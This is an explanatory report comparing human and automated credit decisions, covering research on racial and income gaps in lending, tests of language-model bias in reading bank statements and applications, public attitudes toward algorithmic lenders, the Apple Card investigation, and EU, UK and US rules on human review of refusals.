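American mortgage lenders already rely heavily on software, so researchers can try to estimate how much inequality their staff add. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The researchers knew what the government-backed underwriting software, which can't use race or neighbourhood, had recommended in each case.

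| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in refusals | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Those with the same software recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Those who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes, loans and lenders | 2 points | 1 point |

Recorded risk factors therefore explain most of the gap. Black applicants' credit scores were on average about 40 points lower than White applicants', and their debts were higher relative to their incomes. If every lender had followed the software, the Black–White gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. Lenders refused more people than the software did in every racial group, so removing their discretion would have reduced refusals overall but left the gap almost unchanged.

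Among similar applicants, lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the software had accepted and to approve White applicants whom it had not. Bhutta and colleagues think the remaining gap of 1 to 2 points overstates lenders' bias. Among the 100 largest lenders, those strictest with White applicants had the largest racial gaps, and the most lenient had almost none. This would happen if strict lenders applied the same extra requirements to everyone, such as more savings, and fewer minority applicants met them. Loans from stricter lenders also performed better, so these requirements probably screened out some risk.

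The gap was no smaller at online lenders, which suggests that prejudice in face-to-face meetings was not the main cause. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, especially for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Minority borrowers also received poorer service, according to surveys of people who got a mortgage. An employee who gives an applicant less help with the paperwork may cause a refusal that looks neutral in the records.

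These findings mainly concern whether equally risky applicants are treated equally. They don't show that false-denial rates are equal across groups. In the earlier example, the lender used one cutoff for everyone and still refused 43.8% of the good borrowers in group B. The analysis also takes the credit score and other recorded facts as given, although past discrimination at work or elsewhere may have affected them.

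Staff had more freedom with pandemic loans than with mortgages. Mortgage lenders work under close supervision. A comparable study from the early 1990s found unexplained gaps of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. During the pandemic, bank staff could decide whose application to process first, with little guidance and no losses if they chose badly. Automation probably increases equality more where staff have this freedom than where software and regulators already limit it.

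### The officer an applicant happens to get

An average gap of 1 to 2 points can hide larger differences between employees. An undated World Bank blog post describes research that linked individual American mortgage applications to the loan officer responsible for each. Some officers' applicants were more likely than others' to be refused or to pay a higher rate, even among similar applications at the same lender.

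Minority applicants were also 1.6% less likely to be refused if a minority officer handled the application instead of a White one. The figures were 4.2% for Asian applicants with an Asian officer and 1.8% for Hispanic applicants with a Hispanic officer. If these are percentage points, which the post does not make clear, they are at least as large as most of the gaps that Bhutta and colleagues could not explain. Because White officers are heavily overrepresented, minority applicants are less likely to get an officer of their own race.

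Underwriting software made the loan officer's race matter less for minority applicants. White officers made more loans to minority borrowers when their lenders used it, while minority borrowers gained less from having a minority officer. The researchers found that minority applicants were better off on balance, because White officers far outnumber minority officers.

In mortgage lending, however, the loan officer usually helps the applicant apply and an underwriter makes the decision. An officer who shares an applicant's background may be better at gathering the right documents. Minority officers may also approve or promote some loans that White officers are right to avoid. The post reports no repayment results, so it can't show whether the additional approvals prevented false denials or created false approvals.

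### A score that was harsher on lower-income applicants

Automation can also widen a gap between groups. Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2001), in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, examined 2,266 applications for home-improvement loans that a large American bank received in 1996. They compared applicants with incomes below the local median with those at or above it. To make the comparison fair, they chose cutoffs that would refuse 41.7% of all applicants, the share the bank had refused.

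| Basis for the decision | How much higher the refusal rate was for lower-income applicants |
|---|---|
| The bank's custom score alone | 30.8 points |
| The bank's actual decisions | 23.5 points |
| Statistical model of "judgmental" review | 13.0 points |
| Credit-bureau score alone | 11.4 points |

If the bank had strictly followed its own score, it would have been much harder on lower-income applicants than it actually was. But the "judgmental" result came from a model rather than from people reading files. The researchers built the model from factors they thought a typical underwriter would consider, such as the bureau score, past payment problems and whether the applicant was already a customer. The bureau score produced the smallest gap, and it is as automatic as the custom score.

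The choice of data therefore mattered more than whether a person or a formula made the decision. The custom score counted income directly and also counted how often the applicant had approached finance companies, which often serve poorer borrowers. When Collins and colleagues built their own model from the score's ten factors, the gap was 24.7 points. Dropping three factors, including income and approaches to finance companies, reduced it to 14.4.

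The study had no repayment data, so the smaller gap may not be an improvement. Dropping the three factors would have led the bank to approve more people who couldn't repay if those factors predicted default well, but if they predicted it badly, the bank was refusing lower-income applicants for no good reason. The study is also 25 years old and covers one bank in one metropolitan area, so it provides little evidence about how today's scores perform.

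### Bias in past decisions

A model trained on loans that biased employees approved may learn some of their bias. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied this at an Asian micro-lender whose employees favoured women. Some of the bias came from beliefs about how well women repay, and it faded as employees saw how each customer behaved. The rest came from a preference for women that persisted whatever the employees learned about customers.

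The lender had approved everyone for a time, so the researchers could compare how often men and women who would repay were refused (the false-denial rate). In their simulations, removing either kind of bias narrowed the gap between men and women and raised the lender's profit.

Models trained on the employees' approved loans to predict repayment were less biased than the employees. They still inherited some of the employees' bias, and they did better when the researchers first removed the bias from the decisions behind the training data. A model trained to imitate the employees' approvals would have had no way to correct the bias.

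### Thin credit files

A model can also wrongly deny more applicants in one group because it has less information about them, even if past decisions were unbiased. About a fifth of the applicants near the Peruvian bank's cutoff had thin files, which are credit reports with too little recent borrowing for the bureau to calculate an ordinary score.

In the earlier interview example, half of the 200 applicants have a true default risk of 8% and half have a risk of 32%. With full files, an accurate model would approve the safer half and refuse the other half, including 68 of the 160 people who would repay. With thin files, it can't separate the two halves and refuses everyone. The false-denial rate rises from 42.5% to 100%, although the applicants are just as creditworthy.

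Thin files can also lead to fewer refusals. If 150 of the 200 applicants had the lower risk, the average risk would be 14% and the lender would approve everyone. It would make no false denials but would approve about 16 more people who default than it would with full files. Lack of information hurts good borrowers most when their group's average risk is above the cutoff.

A lender needs more information to tell the safer applicants from the riskier ones. Equifax Peru uses tax, telephone, utility, rent and tuition records to score people with thin files, and Collins and colleagues recommended testing rent and utility payments for lower-income Americans. An officer can also interview the applicant, as officers at the German savings banks did with customers who had no credit history. But if thin files are more common in one group than another, its members will depend more on the judgement of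 whichever officer they get.

Bhutta and colleagues did not study errors of this kind, so the small unexplained gap they found doesn't rule them out. If a noisy credit record makes a safe applicant look risky, their analysis counts the refusal as explained by risk factors.

### Language models that react to names and neighbourhoods

Mortgage lenders have begun to use language models to read applicants' documents. Unlike an ordinary scorecard, these models receive names and other details that may reveal someone's origin. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on artificial bank statements. In one test, the researchers added a deposit from a named person and asked the models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. Nothing else in the statement indicated where the money came from.

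| Sender's name | How often models flagged the deposit as possibly foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the original script | 92.4% |

The figures for names in Latin letters are probably more relevant to American bank statements. They also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the deposits from personal names in Latin letters, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged nearly all of those from non-English names and 40% of those from English names. When Toles and colleagues had the models rate their confidence and kept only the most certain answers, the average gap between English and non-English names fell from 58.3 to 33.1 points.

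The test did not include decisions to approve or refuse credit. A lender that acted on such a flag would probably ask where the money came from, and an applicant who couldn't produce the documents in time might then lose the loan. This could add to the refusals for incomplete or unverified applications that Bhutta and colleagues found. A reviewer could prevent such a refusal, but only by noticing that the flag was based only on a name. Tidalwave, which employs several of the researchers, provided part of the funding.

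*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open language models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many minority residents. Each model decided on every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood and once with the same applicant and loan but a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level. Three of the four models refused the minority-area version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the mostly White ones. The fourth model's decisions barely differed, but when it refused both versions, it tended to give more reasons for refusing the minority-area one.

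Lenders had refused all the applications, so the gaps might differ among typical applicants. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. Telling them to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gap, and sometimes widened it. A lender could instead leave out the percentage of minority residents, which the researchers had included in every application. Names are harder to remove, because a lender needs them to check who paid the applicant.

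## How applicants and the public see automated and human decisions

Applicants rarely learn how often a lender's staff or model makes mistakes. They know whether they got the loan, what reasons the lender gave and whether anyone listened to them. Their opinion of a lending process can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy.

Many people don't know that lenders use models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents from late 2024. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan. From a list of possible benefits, 58% chose faster and easier applications and 44% chose less discrimination than by bank staff, but only 30% chose greater accuracy. The most common worries were that the technology would not account for differences between individuals (59%), that lenders would rely on it too heavily (57%)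 and that its decisions would lack transparency (54%). Overall, respondents saw more benefit than cause for concern.

### Employees or an AI assessing a mortgage

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person considered one of four scenarios, and 197 got the one about mortgages. These 197 people imagined being clients of a bank that charges higher interest to people with a higher risk of default. They rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to assess their risk, and described situations where this would help or do harm. Then they read that the bank now relied on an AI instead, and answered the questions again.

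| What the employee or AI helps decide | Found employees acceptable | Found the AI acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

The AI's rating was about the same for mortgages, jobs and insurance, but the rating for employees varied widely. In the insurance scenario, an insurer's employees had to estimate a person's risk of heart disease, which they may not seem qualified to do. The large gap for mortgages may therefore come as much from confidence in bank staff as from dislike of AI.

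The details of the scenario could also have widened the gap. An insurance company had built the AI using data on past applicants from minority groups, so some participants may have objected to that AI but would have accepted one built by the bank. Everyone also rated the employees before the AI, and that order could have affected the ratings. The participants were judging how the bank should set a rate, and might have felt differently about a refusal. They also could not choose an employee who uses a model, although many lenders work that way.

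In the mortgage scenario, people from minority groups did not differ significantly from others in how they rated the employees or the AI.

### The risks people see

Participants who valued human judgement thought an employee could consider more than the numbers. One mentioned young adults, immigrants and gig workers, who may not have a long credit history. Another said that someone with past difficulties might look risky but now be in a better position. The sentence in the study's title came from the prison scenario, but it expresses the same fear that old records will count against people in automated decisions.

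They also knew that employees can be unfair. They worried about prejudice over race, gender or appearance, about an employee's mood, and about pressure to meet quotas. Some preferred AI for these reasons, and one wrote that it "is not racist". Others expected a model to learn discrimination from past decisions. One participant in the mortgage scenario thought that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision".

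The fear of being reduced to a record appears in earlier research too. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, includes a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues whose title begins "It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage". The study involved 409 people in the UK and included loans among its examples. It did not compare algorithms with human decision-makers, so it can't show whether people would have felt the same about a bank employee who relied on a score.

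### The same predictions from an analyst and a model

People may prefer bank staff because they assume that an AI would make more mistakes. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, tested this by keeping the mistakes the same for a human and a model. They showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, with a prediction of whether each would repay. About half the workers read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the rest that a statistical model had. After each prediction, they learned whether the applicant had repaid. Eight of the ten had, but the predictions were that four of those eight would not, so a lender that followed them would have wrongly refused four applicants.

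The workers rated the analyst and the model about equally until they saw a mistake, then lowered their rating of the model more than their rating of the analyst. By the end, they rated the model's fairness 0.33 standard deviations lower than the analyst's and were 0.53 standard deviations less willing to have their own bank use it. They also found the analyst easier to understand, although they had the same information about both.

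Some of the workers saw predictions in which all four mistakes were about women. This bias lowered the workers' ratings of the model more than their ratings of the analyst, and they rated the biased analyst about as highly as the unbiased model. Two workers who saw the analyst predict that no woman would repay still described the analyst as fair.

This is good evidence that people judge the same decision differently depending on who they think made it. But the workers were observers who had not applied for anything and never met the analyst. There is little direct evidence on whether contact with local staff makes a decision seem fairer or less risky. A proper test would give applicants the same decision and reasons, and randomly vary whether they heard them from a branch employee or read them on a screen.

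In *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that customers generally preferred human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. Customers accepted an algorithm more readily when they could understand how it decided. If a friendly conversation has a similar effect, it could reassure a good borrower who would otherwise give up, but it could also persuade someone to take a loan they can't afford.

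Decisions made by people and AI together have received less attention. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) includes an experiment on who bears responsibility when a bank's loan team sets unfair borrowing limits because of clients' backgrounds. The team is either two people or a person and an AI. The experiment has no fully automated team for comparison.

### What people say and what they choose

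People seem more willing to accept an algorithm when they know what they would gain from it. Law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch surveyed about 4,000 people and describe the results in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* Each person considered one of four decisions, such as a bank loan or a traffic fine, and was randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make it. After reading about the cost, speed and accuracy of both, they could switch. In the bank-loan scenario, 58.4% chose the algorithm.

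The next table covers all four scenarios.

| Condition | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| The algorithm offered a better price | 61% |
| Both offered the same price | 43% |
| The person started with the algorithm | 62% |
| The person started with the human | 42% |
| No information about accuracy | 35% |

Bosri and colleagues told their participants nothing about accuracy or price, so their results resemble the bottom row. This makes the two surveys easier to reconcile than they seem from their headline figures. Someone may generally find a bank employee more acceptable and still choose the algorithm to get a cheaper loan.

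These choices were hypothetical, but an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (2020), a British research organisation, used real money. One participant, the spectator, could move earnings between two others who played bankers, one whose bank approved loans in the usual way and one whose bank used an algorithm. Some of the algorithms used information that could imply a person's sex or ethnicity, such as postcode and salary. Spectators moved twice as much money away from bankers whose banks used these algorithms. However, they were punishing bankers with someone else's money, and did not have to give up a cheaper loan themselves.

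None of this shows how borrowers choose a lender. American car buyers may be unable to act on a preference, because the dealer usually picks the lenders. Borrowers in the randomised car-loan experiment did not know they were part of it.

### Approved and refused applicants

People are also likely to judge a process by whether the outcome favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers told online workers that an algorithm had reviewed their work history, and that they had passed or failed a qualification test. According to Mok and colleagues, research has found that people rate algorithms as fairer when they benefit from the outcome, even if the algorithm is obviously biased against some group.

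If the same is true of credit, a lender can look fairer simply by approving more people, so satisfaction scores, like default rates, mean little without the approval rate. Suppose that at each of two lenders, 90% of approved applicants and 30% of refused ones call the process fair. If the first lender approves 80% of applicants and the second approves 60%, the overall share who call the process fair will be 78% at the first and 66% at the second.

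Complaints can mislead too, because someone who receives a loan they can't afford may be pleased with the lender until the payments become difficult.

### The Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019 that customers could apply for on their phones and start using within minutes. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's and wrote, "Hard to get to a human for a correction though", as PaymentsJournal reports. Many people concluded that the bank's algorithm discriminated against women.

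The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or unintended. Goldman Sachs could identify the reasons for its decision about each person who had complained to the department. Many couples thought sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit records differed, for example because only one partner was on the mortgage.

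Customers' complaints about service were better founded. The bank made them wait six months before they could appeal against a credit limit. US law required it to explain refusals, but not low limits. After the publicity, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days. The regulator concluded that a quicker review process would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment".

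The investigation does not prove that the limits were right. It compared people with similar credit characteristics, and the regulator acknowledged that these can reflect past discrimination. It also did not test whether customers could have repaid more than the bank offered. The bank may have raised the two women's limits because the original ones were too low, or to end the bad publicity. Most of the people who complained had little trouble getting credit elsewhere, so the case provides little evidence about people who struggle to get it.

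Giving the decision back to staff would not obviously have fixed the problem. According to the report, before Congress banned sex discrimination in lending in the 1970s, credit managers relied on their "judgment" and "intuition", and women typically needed a male co-signer. In the year before the report, the regulator had also examined other institutions and found lenders that gave their staff too much discretion.

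### From public trust to lending policy

In the experiment by Mok and colleagues, workers trusted a human analyst more than a model that made exactly the same mistakes. A rule that requires lenders to use human decisions because people trust them more could therefore protect a process that refuses more good borrowers.

Distrust can affect who gets credit, because people who distrust a lender may not apply. Suppose 850 of 1,000 people who want a loan would repay it. If everyone applies, staff would refuse 200 of these good borrowers and approve 650, while a model would refuse 150 and approve 700. But if distrust of the model kept more than about 7% of the good borrowers from applying, the model would approve fewer of them than staff would. The surveys don't measure how many people stay away, or how many of those borrow elsewhere.

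Distrust may also change as people learn about error rates. When one option in the Brookings survey had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% of respondents chose the more accurate option. A lender that published its error rates might persuade some people who now prefer staff decisions to accept automated ones, although the selective labels problem makes the rate of false denials hard to measure.

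### Whether a hearing has value in itself

Some defenders of human review argue that a lender owes reasons and a chance to reply to anyone it refuses, because a refusal can prevent that person from buying a home or keeping a business open. They do not claim that review makes decisions more accurate. A defendant would want to be heard even by a judge who was almost never wrong. On this view, a lender treats applicants badly if it refuses them without listening, even when the refusal is correct.

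The public seems to agree, at least about reasons. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, only 8% thought that accuracy mattered more than an explanation when an AI makes a decision. Some 65% said that a way to appeal would make them more comfortable with AI, while 37% thought that humans should always make the decisions. This does not mean that people care little about accuracy. When Bosri and colleagues asked about a mortgage AI that favoured brunettes, 75% preferred to keep more of the bias if removing it would make the interest rates less accurate. (They might have answered differently about race.)

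Reasons also help applicants decide what to do next. After the Apple Card complaints, Apple and Goldman Sachs began giving some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debts. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them by March 2021. A lender can give reasons without a human decision-maker, since Goldman Sachs had reasons for its automated decisions all along and could have told its customers.

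Giving applicants a real hearing is harder to automate and also easier to fake. An employee with no power to change a decision could listen sympathetically and leave the applicant feeling better about a wrong refusal. A hearing is therefore worthwhile only if the person listening can reverse the decision.

Hearings can be inexpensive if the model still makes the first decision. For the strict lender in the earlier example, a $50 hearing for every refused applicant would cost 4.4% of its profit. If only one in five asked for a hearing, the total would be $3,000, less than 1% of profit. Someone who values hearings only for their accuracy would want the changed decisions to add at least that much profit, while someone who thinks applicants are owed a hearing would pay the $3,000 even if every refusal stood.

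## What law and supervisors require of human review

EU and British law let many refused applicants ask for a person to reconsider the decision. US federal law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused but gives them no right to a human review, so a lender can meet its duty to explain without anyone looking at the application again.

Lawmakers have addressed false approvals more directly than false refusals. EU consumer-credit law, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's rules and US rules on mortgages and credit cards all require lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, but none of them requires a lender to approve someone who would repay.

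### European rights after an automated refusal

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the applicant can ask for a person at the lender to intervene, and can explain their view and contest the decision.

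European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token check does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. At some banks in the ECB's workshops, the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked, which would not meet this standard.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to credit agencies in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left unprotected, because the bank cannot explain the score and the agency, which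 knows how it works, would not count as the decision-maker.

A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The situation is different when an analyst investigates borderline applications and often departs from the score, but the ruling does not specify how much independence is enough.

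A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with the explanation a customer is owed (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

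This kind of explanation can show that the agency has recorded somebody else's debt. It is less useful to someone like the German bank customer living on a severance payment, who needed a person to consider a fact the system could not record.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further than Article 22. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, even if an employee made the final choice. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It also allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay.

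### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Lenders must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that harms them, even if an employee made the decision.

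None of this requires a person to examine every application. A lender could presumably meet the credit rule by having a trained team monitor automated decisions and step in when something looks wrong. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Lenders do not have to meet the oversight duty yet. An amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses affected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) said the delay was needed so that standards and support measures could be in place first. The obligations will apply to systems already on the market when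 they begin only if the systems' design later changes significantly, so some existing scoring models may stay outside the rule for years.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with more permissive rules, in force since February 2026. A lender no longer has to rely on consent, contractual necessity or a specific law to automate a credit decision, although stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The lender must tell applicants about significant automated decisions, let them put their case and contest the outcome, and have a person intervene if they ask.

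These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The Act does not fully define the phrase, but it requires anyone judging the question to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it allows ministers to specify what counts. At the European bank where officers retyped applications until they passed, staff worked on every file but could not reverse a refusal. A British court would probably find no meaningful involvement in those refusals. A car lender's analyst who can approve, refuse or change the terms is probably meaningfully involved. A reviewer who has full authority but nearly always accepts the model's answer, as research on automation bias suggests some will, falls between these two cases.

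Under the British test, as under Article 22, an applicant's rights depend on how the lender made the decision, not on whether it was right. An applicant refused by a model can ask for a person to review the decision, but one refused by a hurried or prejudiced underwriter has no such right under these rules. At the South African lender, branch staff turned down the 123 marginal applicants who later repaid. Neither test would have entitled them to a review, although the EU directive might have, because a scoring model had contributed to the decisions.

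A lender can also avoid the duty to offer review by involving an employee from the start. This may improve its decisions if the employee has time and useful information. Otherwise, the applicant may lose the right to a review without getting a better decision.

### Reasons without review in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and to state the specific reasons or tell applicants how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, whether a person or a model made the decision. The mortgage lawyer Peter Idziak, quoted in Sexton (2026), *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, says lenders can't justify a decision just by attributing it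 to AI.

The Act covers both business and consumer credit, so it is broader than the European rights, which protect individuals but not companies. But it generally does not treat a smaller loan than requested as a refusal if the applicant accepts it. So women in the position of the Peruvian borrowers who took much smaller loans than men would have received no reasons.

A refused applicant can dispute a mistake in a credit report, and the credit bureau must investigate, but the lender does not have to reopen the application. No general federal rule requires a person to review an automated refusal, although particular programmes may. The Federal Housing Administration, for example, requires human review of mortgages that its scorecard refers.

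### Fair-lending rules after the 2026 changes

Until this year, federal rules under the same Act recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group if the practice had no business justification, or if a less discriminatory one would have served the same purpose. The test gave lenders a reason to check whether a factor that excluded many applicants from one group predicted default.

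The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, including through a proxy such as neighbourhood. Disparate-impact liability also survives under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, 2026). Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

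The effects test prompted lenders to examine refusals that nobody had complained about, although it did not measure false denials. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has also told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*.

The same CFPB rule narrows the ban on discriminatory practices that discourage people from applying for credit. The duty to give reasons for a refusal cannot help people who never apply, because they are never refused.

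### What US supervisors expect from banks

In April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on managing models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's output with actual outcomes. The methods depend partly on the data available, which for a credit model usually means repayment on approved loans. The guidance does not mention refused applicants, overrides or human review of individual decisions. It is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face criticism solely for ignoring it.

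The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the guidance, also withdrew instructions that had dealt with overrides in detail. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) had divided them into three types:

- policy overrides, which follow a special rule for certain applications;
- informational overrides, which rely on facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank;
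- intuitive overrides, which rest on "gut feeling".

Banks were supposed to count each type of override and measure how the loans performed. A bank that did so could learn whether its staff's soft information was more useful than their hunches, at least for overrides that approved a loan. It would still not know whether the people refused by override would have repaid.

EU law has a similar requirement for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. They must record overrides of a borrower's rating and analyse how those loans performed, including a breakdown by the employee who made the override. This requirement also covers only loans that were made.

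The OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners on 4 November that covers credit decisions, among other uses. Following an executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what earlier guidance called AI. Under the framework, decisions with more serious consequences "may warrant" more direct human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that this can mean human-in-the-loop review or a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene.

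The framework sets no enforceable requirements. A footnote says that the framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and directs examiners to the April guidance for other models. An ordinary credit scorecard therefore falls mainly under the April guidance, which does not discuss human review. Examiners may ask about it anyway. Sexton, citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks what human oversight they had over automated systems, including in lending.

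### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. It said the OCC had not addressed the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It also said the framework does not make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for AI risks and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

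The last complaint has some basis. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and says banks need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, boards may set such a limit, and the framework discusses boards' responsibilities, though in optional terms.

The complaint about unexplained refusals is harder to assess, because banks already have to give specific reasons and the framework says that AI does not change their legal obligations. Better Markets is partly concerned that supervisors are leaving banks to judge their own compliance. In a broader report the week before, it called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models. A bank could explain every refusal accurately and still refuse too many good borrowers. Audits could detect that, but only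 with evidence of whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### Officials who doubt human-in-the-loop review

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered checking individual outputs an inadequate safeguard for generative AI. They wanted firms instead to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which they use AI, as firms did for the same processes before adopting it.

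Their warning followed similar complaints from the industry. In February, firms told the Bank of England that existing controls were under strain as generative systems and agents moved into core processes, according to *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). A lender that received 10,000 applications a day and allowed 20 minutes to check each one would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. Even diligent reviewers could miss a fault in the process, such as a model wrongly refusing seasonal workers, because each refusal may look reasonable until someone compares many of them.

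The officials were discussing generative AI in finance generally, not credit scoring, and their remarks do not affect an applicant's legal right to human intervention. Making a manager responsible for the whole process could also leave false denials uncorrected, because only defaults appear in the lender's accounts. To prevent this, the lender would also have to make the manager responsible for an estimate of false denials.

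### What review on request leaves out

The rules reach the two errors very unevenly.

| Rule | False denials | False approvals |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and its UK replacement | Human review if the applicant asks | No direct protection |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Human review on request, even after a partly automated assessment | Lender may lend only if repayment is likely |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Staff must be able to override the system | The same |
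| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Reasons for refusal | No direct protection |
| US rules on mortgages and credit cards | No direct protection | Lender must assess ability to repay |
| US model guidance (not binding) | Little, because outcomes are missing | Comparison of predictions with repayment |

A right to review helps only the refused applicants who use it. The strict lender in the earlier examples refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 210 of those refused would have repaid. If one in five refused applicants asks for a review, and those who ask are typical of the group, the reviewer sees 60 applicants, 42 of whom would repay. Suppose the reviewer approves 21 of these 42, along with 3 of the 18 who would default. The lender earns $6,000 on these loans, or $3,000 after spending $50 on each review, but the reviews correct only 10% of the false denials.

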